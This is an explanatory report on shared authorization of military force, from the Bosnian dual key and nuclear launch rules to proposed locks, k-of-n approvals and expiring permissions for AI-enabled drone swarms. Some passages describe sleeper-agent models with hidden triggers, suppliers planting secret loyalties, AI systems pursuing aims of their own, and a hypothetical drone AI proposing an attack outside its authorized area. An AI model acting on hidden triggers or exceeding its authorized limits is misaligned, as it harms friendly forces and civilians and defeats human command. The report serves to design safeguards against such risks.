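NATO sometimes withheld its approval too. After a Serb missile brought down a British jet near Goražde in April 1994, NATO commanders complained that the peacekeepers had asked the pilot to pass over a tank several times to confirm that the tank was attacking. NATO's southern commander then said he would approve no more attacks on such minor targets. NATO also rejected a UN general's proposal to bomb Bosnian government forces that had broken agreements around Sarajevo.

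### Srebrenica, July 1995

Srebrenica was a "safe area" with a Dutch battalion to protect it. A request for close air support from there had to pass through several hands:

1. The Dutch commander asked the UN's regional headquarters in Tuzla.
2. Tuzla passed the request to UN headquarters for Bosnia, in Sarajevo.
3. Sarajevo checked it and sent it to the overall UN headquarters in Zagreb.
4. In Zagreb, the force commander, General Bernard Janvier, advised Akashi, who made the decision.
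5. NATO cleared its aircraft to attack, and controllers on the ground guided the pilots.

The United Nations report traces what happened to the requests:

| Date | Reason for the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Tank fire hit a Dutch observation post | Tuzla agreed, but the chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it because he thought air power was only for a last resort |
| July 8 | Tanks hit the same post again | Sarajevo preferred to withdraw the soldiers, and Serb troops took the post |
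| July 10, evening | Serb infantry approached the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo agreed, but Janvier waited for daylight |
| July 11, morning | Serb forces had not withdrawn | Akashi approved it at 12:17 p.m., and the first bombs fell at about 2:40, after the town had fallen |

A misunderstanding wasted much of the last morning. The Dutch believed that NATO would begin large air strikes at 6:50 a.m., so they took shelter and waited, while their superiors waited to hear that the Serbs had resumed their attack. A new Dutch request then took about half an hour longer than it should have to reach Sarajevo. Accounts differ on whether it was incomplete, on the wrong form or delayed by a broken fax line. Meanwhile, NATO's aircraft, which had been in the air since 6:00, had to return to Italy to refuel.

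That paperwork was unnecessary because officials in Zagreb still considered a written request from July 9 open. They needed only current targets and word that the Serbs had ignored a warning.

Two aircraft finally dropped two bombs. Serb forces threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees if the bombing continued. The Dutch defense minister asked Akashi to stop it, and he did.

NATO had not refused any of these requests. The problem was mostly on the UN side, where officials at four levels could each stop a request. If each level approved 80 percent of justified requests and decided independently, only 41 percent (0.8⁴) would get UN approval, and NATO could still refuse those.

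Refusals could also go unreported to senior officials. On July 9 an aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no requests, which was true only because Sarajevo had turned down the requests before they reached Zagreb. The official who briefed the Security Council the next day apparently did not know about the requests either.

### Did the dual key cause the paralysis?

Participants in a 2015 conference on Srebrenica agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). Bihać is good evidence of this, because the UN generals wanted close air support for their own troops but could not get it in time. General Jean Cot, then the force commander, thought it unacceptable for someone in New York to decide about the safety of his units.

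But many of the people at the UN who could approve bombing did not want to. Kofi Annan, who ran UN peacekeeping during the war and was Secretary-General by 1999, admitted this in the UN report. He and his colleagues feared that bombing would make the UN a party to the war, that they might be unable to stop it once it began, that it would disrupt humanitarian aid, and that the Serbs would retaliate against peacekeepers. The last fear was reasonable, since Serb forces had taken about 150 UN personnel hostage in April 1994 and more in May 1995.

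Governments were divided in much the same way. The United States, which had no ground troops in Bosnia, favored bombing, while countries whose soldiers could become hostages were more reluctant. Bucknam argues that members of the Security Council never settled their differences and left the peacekeepers with an impossible task. Giving NATO the only key would not have removed the disagreement, because the Netherlands, Britain and France were all NATO members, and a NATO government made the request that ended the bombing on July 11.

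The disagreement probably explains most of the reluctance, and the procedure made that reluctance easy to act on. A staff officer in Sarajevo could discourage a request by telephone without his superiors having to decide anything. The procedure also helped the attackers, because an enemy can stop an attack that needs two approvals by intimidating only one approver, and the UN had hundreds of exposed soldiers. Serb documents suggest that the offensive at first had limited aims, and that Serb commanders decided to take the whole area only after advancing more easily than they had expected.

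It is less certain that earlier bombing would have saved the town. David Harland, a UN official who worked on the report, saw a "prima facie case" that the failure to use air power contributed greatly to the town's fall, according to RFE/RL. But he said Janvier had told him air power would not have been effective in that terrain. RFE/RL also reports that Janvier turned down all five Dutch requests, whereas according to the UN's more detailed account, the early ones were refused in Sarajevo.

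### How the arrangement changed

After Srebrenica, ministers from 15 countries met in London on July 21 and warned that an attack on Goražde would bring a "substantial and decisive response". NATO soon extended the threat to the other remaining safe areas. Boutros-Ghali gave the UN's authority to approve air strikes to the force commander. This removed Akashi and UN headquarters in New York from the decision, but NATO and UN commanders still both had to agree.

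On August 28 a mortar shell killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so the UN's key had passed to General Rupert Smith, the commander in Sarajevo. Smith hid his intentions from the Serbs while he waited for a group of peacekeepers to leave Serb-held territory. At about 8 p.m., some nine hours after the attack, he turned his key without consulting his UN superiors or the countries that had supplied his troops. His NATO counterpart agreed, and the bombing began early on August 30.

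The dual key was still in place, but this time it caused little delay. This is the best evidence that political disagreement had been a larger problem than the dual key itself. It isn't conclusive, because the UN had also shortened its chain of approval and withdrawn many people who could have been taken hostage.

Acting quickly also had drawbacks. When UN headquarters learned of Smith's decision six hours later, it had not yet seen confirmation of who had fired the shell. Akashi told the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials were not in a position to stop the operation. The two commanders had agreed to continue until both judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended, so the right to veto the start of the bombing did not clearly include the right to end it.

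### How do armed forces usually divide authority?

In conventional operations, commanders decide in advance which attacks subordinates may make on their own and which they must refer to a higher commander. Most attacks don't need a second organization's consent.

Rules of engagement set out when, where and how troops may use force. On August 31, 1995, for example, NATO's aircraft could have bombed through bad weather but did not attack because their rules required pilots to see their targets. Such rules normally preserve the right of self-defense.

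Air defense units also receive weapon control orders, which a commander can adjust quickly as the danger changes. In the usual American and NATO terms, "weapons free" lets a unit fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" lets it fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" lets it fire only in self-defense or on a specific order.

These orders don't prevent mistakes about what the target is. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers fired in self-defense. A British inquiry found that the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited its view of the aircraft around it.

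Who must approve a planned strike often depends on how many civilians it is likely to kill. Staff estimate the number from the weapon, the building and the people probably nearby, and if it exceeds a limit, a more senior person must decide. In the 2003 Iraq war, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all. Commanders may have proposed only strikes they were sure he would accept, but nothing in the record shows that his review stopped a bad one.

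This system relies on the estimate being right. If a database lists a school as a barracks, as it did before the 2026 strike in Minab, planners may expect almost no civilian deaths, and the target may never reach the senior approver. The extra scrutiny goes to attacks that planners already know are dangerous to civilians.

Exceptions for urgent attacks can also come to cover most strikes. According to a 2021 New York Times investigation, an American special operations unit in Syria was calling about 80 percent of its air strikes self-defense by late 2018, which let it avoid much of the usual review. Some of those claims may have been sound, but a force that lets officers choose a faster approval route needs to check how often they use it.

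### Locks for portable missiles

Some proposed controls for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are more like the locks on nuclear weapons. One person can carry such a missile and use it against an airliner. In November 2002, attackers in Mombasa, Kenya, fired two at an Israeli passenger jet and missed.

The next year the G8 group of large economies agreed to study launch controls that would prevent unauthorized use of new missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their arms export rules, later called for such controls in new designs as the technology became available. It added that the controls should not make the missile less effective for its legal user, a condition that reflects the always/never dilemma.

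During Syria's civil war, some analysts suggested giving rebels missiles that would work only within a certain area or until a certain date. The US government declined to supply them because it feared they would reach terrorists. In 2014, after Islamic State captured American equipment in Iraq, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed remote "kill switches" for heavier weapons as well.

Coded locks still don't appear to be standard on portable missiles. Governments have said little about why, but some difficulties are clear. A jet flying at 250 meters per second covers five kilometers in 20 seconds, so a soldier who sees one has no time to ask for a code. Headquarters would have to unlock the missile beforehand, perhaps for a day, and anyone who stole it that day could fire it. A missile that checks its location by satellite may fail when an enemy jams the signal. Buyers may also fear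 a hidden kill switch, as Pakistani officials did when they considered American nuclear locks. Hundreds of thousands of older missiles also have no lock.

A simpler way to limit a weapon's use is to control the supply of a part that gets used up. A Stinger missile needs a small battery unit that lasts less than a minute and can't be reused, so a supplier could hand out only a few of these units at a time. But a battery is easier to copy than a well-made coded lock. Governments have relied more on counting missiles, storing them apart from their launching mechanisms, and buying back or destroying surplus ones.

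### What is different from nuclear weapons?

Nuclear crews train constantly for an order that none has received since 1945, while conventional forces may attack hundreds of targets a day. A safeguard that failed once in 10,000 uses would probably fail at least once in a campaign as large as the 2026 air war against Iran, which involved 13,000 strikes. Delays also add up to more in conventional operations, because they recur with every attack. But a wrong conventional strike does far less damage than a wrong nuclear launch, so it makes sense to accept a less certain check if it is much faster.

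The time available for approval varies more in conventional operations than it does for nuclear weapons. An air defense crew might have seconds to decide, while planners may have known about a bridge or a factory for years. A single rule for both would either be too slow for the air defense crew or omit checks that planners have time to make on the factory.

Elaborate locks are harder to justify on cheap weapons used in large numbers. A small attack drone may cost a few hundred dollars, which is less than a tamper-resistant lock might cost, and an army may use thousands of drones in a month. An army also cannot screen everyone who carries a missile or flies a drone as closely as the Air Force screens its launch officers.

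Conventional units must also be able to fight when they are cut off. An infantry company under attack can't wait for a code to arrive, whereas a nuclear bomb can stay in its vault without one. Commanders therefore have to decide beforehand what a unit may do without approval, and those permissions will cover many of the attacks made under the greatest pressure.

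## How could multi-party authorization be built into AI-enabled forces?

Multi-party authorization requires at least k of n designated approvers to agree before a force may act. Conventional forces could not wait for that agreement before every shot, so a workable version has to cover a few important decisions, such as how many armed drones may fly and where. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, adapts nuclear practice to this problem. He wrote it for Forethought, a research organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, and he groups the safeguards under three aims:

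- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders.
- Containment means that an attacker who takes over one command post gets only part of the force.
- Soundness of command means that somebody checks the order itself. More than one party may have to agree to commit the force, or subordinates may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

### Why automation concentrates control

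When a general orders an army to take an island, officers at each level work out what the order means for the units below them. Torges points out that these officers usually obey but can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse a plainly unlawful one. A bad order therefore doesn't automatically reach everyone.

AI is starting to replace these people from the bottom up. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, one pilot directs several drones that do work other pilots used to do. At the next level, a lead drone receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defenses in a sector, and divides the work among a swarm. Torges sees no reason in principle why this couldn't continue until one person commands a network of machines that carry out every order.

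The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few people control a decisive share of the force. An attacker who wants to control half of a 1,000-drone force must compromise 500 people if each drone has its own operator, but only five if each operator supervises 100 drones.

Torges considers three kinds of attacker: foreign hackers, insiders planning a coup, and AI systems that make catastrophic mistakes or pursue aims of their own. He also expects competition to push armed forces toward this kind of concentration even if nobody wants it, because automated forces should be cheaper and faster.

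One advantage of having fewer posts is that a force can guard them better. It could screen five controllers as thoroughly as nuclear launch officers, but probably not 500 drone pilots. Concentration is therefore more certain to increase the damage from a successful attack than to make one more likely.

### Integrity and containment

To protect the integrity of command, Torges relies on cryptographic authentication and hardening the systems that convey authority. That protection has to cover the drones' software and the list of approvers as well as the orders.

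*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) suggests several ways for AI developers to protect their models from tampering, which weapons makers could copy. Different teams would control different stages of development, and at least two people would review every piece of code. Developers would also calculate a digital fingerprint of each finished model, store it in several safe places and regularly check that the model still matches. This exposes later changes but not hidden behavior trained into the model before the fingerprint was calculated. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) warns that a model with such hidden behavior, called a "sleeper agent", could behave normally in tests but attack friendly forces when it meets a particular trigger.

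Containing a breach means limiting how much of the force any one post can control and avoiding vulnerabilities that the whole force shares. A military could divide 1,000 drones into ten groups of 100, each with its own approvers and keys, so that someone who stole one group's keys would control at most 100 drones. But if all ten groups run the same software, one flaw could still give an attacker control of all 1,000.

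Buying from several suppliers reduces that risk but requires more training, spare parts and testing. Some risk remains, because separately written programs can share faults and two suppliers may build on the same AI model.

### One person, one supplier

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments should buy it from several providers. They also want several government bodies to oversee its development and use.

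The amount of force needed for a coup is hard to estimate. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In an army of several hundred thousand, that may be less than 1 percent of the soldiers. Limiting each commander to, say, 10 percent of the drones would therefore do little to prevent a coup if one commander's drones were all near the capital.

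Where a force may operate could matter more than its size. To make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests multi-party authorization, a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in certain places. It doesn't work out the details of these measures.

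Davidson and colleagues want several suppliers because a single one could build the same secret loyalty into every system. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, want states to be able to replace suppliers because they worry that a company could restrict what a state may do by changing its model or withdrawing it. They wrote after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

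In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models only produce analysis. State-owned software assigns each task to a model, applies the rules, keeps records and blocks any important action until authorized people approve it. If one supplier withdraws, the state can plug in another model or continue in a simpler mode. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested the design.

The two proposals conflict over who should set the limits. Wei and Shu want the state to control what a model refuses to do. Davidson and colleagues want suppliers to enforce some limits through their contracts and software, because a leader trying to seize power can't remove those limits alone. If a single official controls Wei and Shu's state-owned software, that official can replace any model that refuses to help. Requiring joint approval to replace a model or change the rules would partly solve this problem while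 still letting the state change suppliers.

### Permission given in advance

Drones often act too fast, too slowly or in too many places at once for a person to follow. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" for them, modeled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

A commander would prepare a directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would rehearse the mission in a simulation, slowed down for a fast cyber defense or sped up for a months-long undersea patrol, so that a person could judge each decision. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the law that applies, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also set out each person's responsibilities and cover safety, recovery of damaged equipment,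 and records for later review.

The medical comparison also gives reason for caution, since Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. War is at least as unpredictable, and an enemy will look for situations the directive left out. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions and that it will behave consistently. This makes the machine more predictable but does not help the commander foresee more situations.

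*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase, "meaningful human command", for a looser arrangement. It defines "meaningful human control" as direct oversight of a machine by a person who can intervene. Under meaningful human command, a person sets the purpose and limits, and the machine decides how to carry out the mission, much as a junior officer would.

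In their fictional example, a robot vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 percent, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterward.

Allowing more freedom when contact is lost seems sensible for an ambulance, because waiting might kill the patient. But if an armed drone followed the same rule, an enemy could remove its limits by jamming the radio. Expiring permissions avoid this, because a drone that loses contact can keep only the authority it already has, and only for a limited time.

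### What exists already

Armed forces have adopted AI much faster than they have adopted new ways of approving its use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists AI-enabled weapons and planning systems, including drone swarms, that armed forces have demonstrated or deployed. But Hepworth and colleagues think it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use. The disagreement may be mostly about definitions, since people differ on whether a weapon is fully autonomous if it chooses its own target within an area that a person chose.

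The US Air Force's planned robotic wingmen, called collaborative combat aircraft, are at an earlier stage. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) draws on experience flight-testing such aircraft. The Pentagon's autonomy command, AUTOWARCOM, would also be a natural place to test new approval rules. *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* (Tucker, 2026) describes the command's task as large but notes that it isn't starting from scratch.

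| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Coded locks and two-person launch | Deployed for nuclear weapons |
| AI that lists and ranks targets | Deployed, for example by US Central Command in 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
| k-of-n signatures and secret sharing | Deployed in finance and computer security |
| Weapons that expire | Deployed in a simple form, in landmines that destroy themselves after a set time |
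| Robotic wingmen | Prototypes, which Search describes testing |
| Advance control directives and meaningful human command | Proposed |
| Replaceable models behind a state-owned approval layer | Proposed by Wei and Shu |
| Limits on the autonomous force one person commands | Proposed |
| Joint approval and PAL-like locks for drone swarms | Proposed |

### Two of three

The simplest form of joint approval has two approvers and requires both to agree. This makes misuse much harder, but either approver's absence blocks a legitimate attack. Adding a third approver and requiring any two to agree mostly solves this problem, because one approver can be absent without blocking the attack.

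Suppose an enemy secretly controls each approver 1 percent of the time, and each is unavailable 10 percent of the time. Assume that all of these events are independent. Under a two-of-three rule, the enemy must control at least two approvers:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

A legitimate order gets through if at least two approvers are available:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2 percent

| Rule | Enemy can authorize an attack | Approvers available for a legitimate attack |
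|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 90% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 99% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 81% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 99.1% |
| The commander plus either of two others | 0.02% | 89.1% |

Requiring two of three approvers is better than relying on one approver on both counts, so the always/never dilemma is less severe when a force can assign more approvers. The last row is for commanders who don't want two other officers to be able to order an attack without them. Its availability is about eight percentage points lower than with two of three.

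These figures depend heavily on approvers failing independently. If a tenth of the enemy's successes came from a flaw in a device that every approver uses, the enemy could authorize an attack about 0.12 percent of the time under a two-of-three rule and 0.10 percent under a three-of-five rule, so two more approvers would hardly help. If jamming cut off all the approvers at once 10 percent of the time, adding approvers could not raise availability above 90 percent.

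A patient enemy is also more dangerous than it would seem from the percentages. Over a year, 0.03 percent of the time is about two and a half hours, and an enemy who knows which approvers it controls can wait for those hours. A force should therefore replace keys and rotate approvers often enough that a compromise doesn't last.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch, as regulators do for civil nuclear safety. A conventional force could set a similar limit for misuse and then choose k and n to meet it. But nobody knows the rate at which enemies compromise approvers, and the 1 percent used here is only an example.

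### Secret sharing or separate signatures?

One of the two main ways a force can enforce a k-of-n rule is secret sharing, which divides an unlock code into n shares so that any k of them reveal it. For example, suppose the code is 42 and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 15, and adds it to the code once for the first officer, twice for the second and three times for the third. Their shares are 57, 72 and 87. The first two officers see that their shares differ by 15, subtract 15 from 57, and get 42.

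One share on its own should reveal nothing about the code, so the computer does the arithmetic on a "clock" that returns to 0 after 96. Every code from 0 to 96 is then equally likely to an officer who knows only that the first share is 57. Real systems use the same method with far larger numbers.

Secret sharing suits a code that officers rarely need, such as one that opens a store of drones if headquarters is destroyed. It is less suitable for daily orders, because once two officers have combined their shares, anyone who has the whole code can use it again without them.

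With separate signatures, each approver signs the same order with a private key, and the weapon counts the valid signatures. Nobody assembles a master code, and the record shows who approved. The weapon has to receive and check several signatures, but modern electronics can do this easily. A more complex method, called threshold signing, lets approvers jointly produce one ordinary signature without ever assembling the key. This saves radio time, but the force may need a separate record of who took part.

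### A design for one brigade

Suppose a brigade has 200 armed drones and three approvers: the brigade commander, an operations officer at division headquarters and an officer at an air operations center. The commander could approve small attacks alone, but larger or riskier ones would need two of the three. The other two officers would also have authority over the brigade's drones, so they could lawfully approve an attack together if the commander were dead or out of contact. The numbers below are only examples.

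| Decision | Commander alone | Two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Size of force | Up to 20 armed drones in the air at once | More than 20 |
| Area | Within the brigade's own sector, away from towns | Towns, or anywhere outside the sector |
| Target class | Armored vehicles, missile launchers and working radars | People, buildings, and vehicles that civilians also use |
| Duration | Up to 30 minutes | Longer than 30 minutes, or a second renewal |
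| Change of mission | Any change that only removes targets, area or time | Any change that adds them |

Suppose a brigade has 200 drones and lets its commander launch up to 20 without a second signature. A commander who wanted to launch 100 could send five groups of 20, so the limit must apply to all the drones in the air rather than to each order. The brigade could enforce this without a central computer by setting 20 particular drones to accept orders signed by the commander alone and the other 180 to require two signatures.

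Each drone would have a lock on the circuit that releases or detonates its weapon, much like the PAL on a warhead. The lock would be a small device, separate from the drone's AI, that checks signatures, location and time. Checking the target class would still depend partly on the AI's judgment.

Every permission would expire, and the weapon would then disarm, as in the time-limited drone orders described earlier. The lock would count the minutes since takeoff with its own timer, so that false satellite signals could not extend the mission. Some American landmines already destroy themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, though a mine is a much simpler case because it stays where soldiers put it.

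A permission could also end early. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) recommends that commanders set confidence thresholds and automatic circuit breakers before a fight, partly because opposing algorithms could react to each other and start a runaway crisis. The locks could, for example, disarm the swarm if it attacked ten targets in a minute when planners had expected ten in an hour. An enemy might try to trip the breaker with many decoys, so the breaker should pause the attack pending a new decision instead of canceling the mission.

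Any one approver could order a pause, because stopping is usually safer than attacking. With three approvers, however, an enemy would control at least one about 3 percent of the time and could use that approver to block attacks, so two of the three should be able to lift a pause.

At least one approver should judge the target using evidence other than the brigade's AI report. The air operations officer could receive radar images directly from another unit, examine them without the AI's labels and record a conclusion before seeing the commander's. If no separate source exists, the screen should show this, and the officer should count the two approvals as one check of the target.

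Some refusals went unreported in Bosnia. To prevent this, requests should go to all three approvers at once, and each approver should be able to see the others' refusals.

The rules also need protection from the people they limit. Replacing an approver, raising the 20-drone limit or installing new software should require approval from people outside the brigade. Otherwise, an attacker could change the rule to require only one approval and then give the order.

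### One attack under jamming

Suppose the brigade wants to send 40 drones against air defenses in a valley 5 kilometers wide and 8 kilometers long. The staff request permission to strike radars, missile launchers and supply trucks there between 0600 and 0640. The request needs two approvals because of the number of drones, the length of the mission and the inclusion of trucks, which civilians also use.

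The division officer's connection is down. The commander approves, and the air operations officer approves too after finding launchers in a separate set of radar images. The locks on 40 drones accept the order, and the other 160 drones stay locked. Each of the 40 carries one warhead, so the swarm can make at most 40 attacks, even if the drones lose contact with each other.

At 0612 the enemy jams the link to headquarters. Under the permission, the drones may attack only radars that are transmitting once they have been out of contact for two minutes, so from 0614 they may no longer attack trucks or launchers. A simple receiver can detect a transmission, but telling a military truck from a civilian one takes much more judgment.

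At 0618, headquarters learns that refugees in trucks are entering the valley but can't reach the drones. If trucks were still on the list, the refugees would be in danger for up to 22 minutes. The narrower permission protects most of them, though not anyone near a working radar. An enemy could also put a cheap transmitter beside a school, and the lock would not detect the trick.

Jamming can also affect navigation. If a drone may be 300 meters from where its instruments show it, its lock should open only when the drone appears to be at least 300 meters inside the boundary. This leaves about 81 percent of the valley open to attack. A possible error of 1 kilometer leaves only 45 percent.

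At 0625 one drone's camera finds a missile launcher 600 meters outside the valley. The AI proposes an attack because it concludes, perhaps correctly, that the commander would want one, but the lock blocks the attack. The launcher survives and may later shoot down an aircraft.

The enemy then recovers a crashed drone. It contains the keys for checking orders but not those for signing them, so the enemy can't extend the mission or command the other drones. At 0640 the remaining drones disarm and turn back.

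The enemy has saved its trucks and launchers by jamming, but it has not gained control of any armed drones. A ten-minute permission would have expired before the refugees arrived, but it would have given the swarm little time to attack. Commanders who face frequent jamming will want long permissions, which should have the narrowest target lists.

### Is there time for two approvals?

Joint approval would take up some of the time that witnesses in Oliverio's report already thought too short. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that asking someone to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late in the process. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* similarly places control mainly in the system's design, and expresses doubt that last-minute human oversight can reliably make up for a bad design.

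The brigade's design fits this view because the two approvers agree on limits before takeoff rather than on each shot. If agreement takes ten minutes, the mission is delayed by ten minutes, no matter how many targets the drones find. Defense against incoming missiles would need standing permission to fire, because even one person may be too slow to approve each shot.

But people who approve limits early have less information. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want an operator to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, and a named person to be accountable for each engagement. That is practical for a bridge that planners have studied for months, but not for a swarm out of radio contact, so a force that insisted on it would have to give up swarm attacks of that kind. Whether a force should give them up depends on how well the limits alone can protect civilians, which nobody has shown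 in combat.

Allies may also disagree about how much review is enough. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, asks whose rule should govern when two NATO members share an autonomous system but set different thresholds for lethal action. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold, in machine-readable form, before the system enters service. A shared lock could then apply the stricter rule, but this would in effect give the more cautious ally a veto.

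### Cost and enemy disruption

Staffing may cost more than the locks. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes roughly five people, allowing for leave and training, so three approvers for each brigade would require about 15. A force with 30 brigades would need 450, all with enough training to question a target. Brigades could share the two approvers at higher headquarters, but those officers would have less time for each request and could become a common point of failure.

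A force could put one good lock on a launch rack that holds 50 very cheap drones. This would prevent theft and unauthorized launches but would not enforce a time limit or a boundary once the drones are in flight. Forethought accepts that some safeguards would slow adoption and favors those that do not significantly weaken a country against foreign competitors.

An enemy can also try to kill or intimidate the approvers, or jam their communications. Putting them in different places with different communications makes this harder. If an emergency rule lets one commander act alone when the others don't answer, a commander planning a coup, or an enemy who controls that commander, only needs to silence the others. An emergency rule should therefore allow defense and withdrawal but no new attacks, even though the force will sometimes miss an opportunity.

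### Why would commanders agree?

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, because both help them keep control of their own forces. He expects more resistance to soundness of command, because it limits commanders, who usually have to agree to it. The nuclear record partly supports him. Kennedy ordered locks to keep allies and his own officers from using nuclear weapons without authorization, but no president has accepted a rule requiring a second person to agree to a launch.

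The person at the top may welcome containment less than Torges suggests when it applies to them. A general may gladly limit each brigade commander to 20 drones but object to needing a second signature to use the whole army's 10,000. Davidson and colleagues propose that nobody should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that rule has to cover both the general and the head of state.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. But they think leaders have a reason to accept the safeguards early, because nobody knows who will hold power later and each leader can benefit from limits on the others. A commander might also value a second signature as protection against blame, or against an impostor who has stolen the commander's key. These reasons are strongest before a crisis, while the system is still being designed. A leader who already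 commands an automated force would have to give up power to share control of it.

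## Who can stop an order that is genuine but wrong?

In late 1973, during Richard Nixon's presidency, Air Force Major Harold Hering was training to join a Minuteman missile crew. Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from training and in 1975 discharged him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership".

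At Hering's hearing, the Air Force argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being". General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to launch. Hering denied this. He said he would have obeyed, but with a troubled conscience if nobody had told him what checks there were on the president.

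Checking codes could not have resolved Hering's question, because a deranged president's identity code would still be genuine. But the Air Force also had a point, because an officer in an underground bunker cannot assess the president's mind. Anyone who could stop a genuine but terrible order would probably have to be closer to the president.

### The president's sole authority

The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a way to restrain the military. After bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, American forces planned to drop another atomic bomb on August 19, 1945. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) reports that President Truman, who had just learned of the plan, told them not to use another without his explicit approval. The written directive for the first bombs had cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, but not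 the president's. Knight-Boyle traces the formal policy to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

Many other nuclear-armed states give a defense minister or the head of the general staff an important role in authorizing nuclear use, according to War on the Rocks. American presidents have usually consulted their advisers, but Kos and Gibbons found that presidents did not always take the advice.

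Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check on a president's nuclear orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behavior, told the military to contact him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out such an order. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls knowing nothing about this instruction and asks who was really in charge. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order.

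Knight-Boyle points out that nobody would have been obliged to follow either instruction. Such arrangements might stop a disastrous order but might also let unelected officials secretly block a lawful one.

### The 2017 Senate hearing

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned three experts about what would happen if a president ordered a nuclear strike without good reason. The hearing, published in 2019 as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, was the first on the subject by either house's foreign relations committee since 1976.

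General Robert Kehler, who had led US Strategic Command, said the military must refuse an illegal order, including a nuclear one. A lawful strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. If he had doubted an order's legality, he would have said "I have a question about this" and "I am not ready to proceed". A senator asked what would happen next, and Kehler said he did not know exactly.

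Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, suggested that if a commander refused an order, the president could tell the defense secretary to order the commander to act, and could replace either of them if the commander still resisted. McKeon thought this would be a constitutional crisis. A refusal could therefore delay the order and alert other people, but a determined president might eventually find someone willing to obey.

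Peter Feaver, the political scientist who named the always/never dilemma, told the senators that if the military wakes the president to report incoming missiles, the president has minutes to decide, and the system will almost certainly carry out the order. He said that if an angry president instead wakes the military, a strike needs the cooperation of many people, who will ask what is going on.

Former officials told Knight-Boyle that an order out of the blue was extremely unlikely to succeed. She worries more about a president who acts erratically during a war, when a nuclear strike is easier to justify. One former official, Greg Weaver, gave her the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He thought it could be proportionate if planners could show it would do so. Its legality would depend partly on a forecast that could be wrong.

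### Would a second signature help?

Senator Tom Udall told the witnesses that the president was the only exception to the two-person rule in the nuclear chain of command. He asked whether another official, such as the vice president, should have to agree to a first strike. McKeon doubted that it was wise to dilute the president's authority. Five days later, Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman published a more detailed proposal. Members of Congress have introduced others.

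| Proposal | Who would have to act | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, reintroduced in January 2025 | Congress approves the strike | A nuclear first strike |
| Nuclear First Strike Security Act, May 2025 | The defense secretary certifies to Congress that the order is valid and legal | A nuclear first strike |
| Betts and Waxman's proposal, 2017 | The defense secretary certifies that the order is from the president, and the attorney general certifies that it is legal | First use, except under enemy attack |

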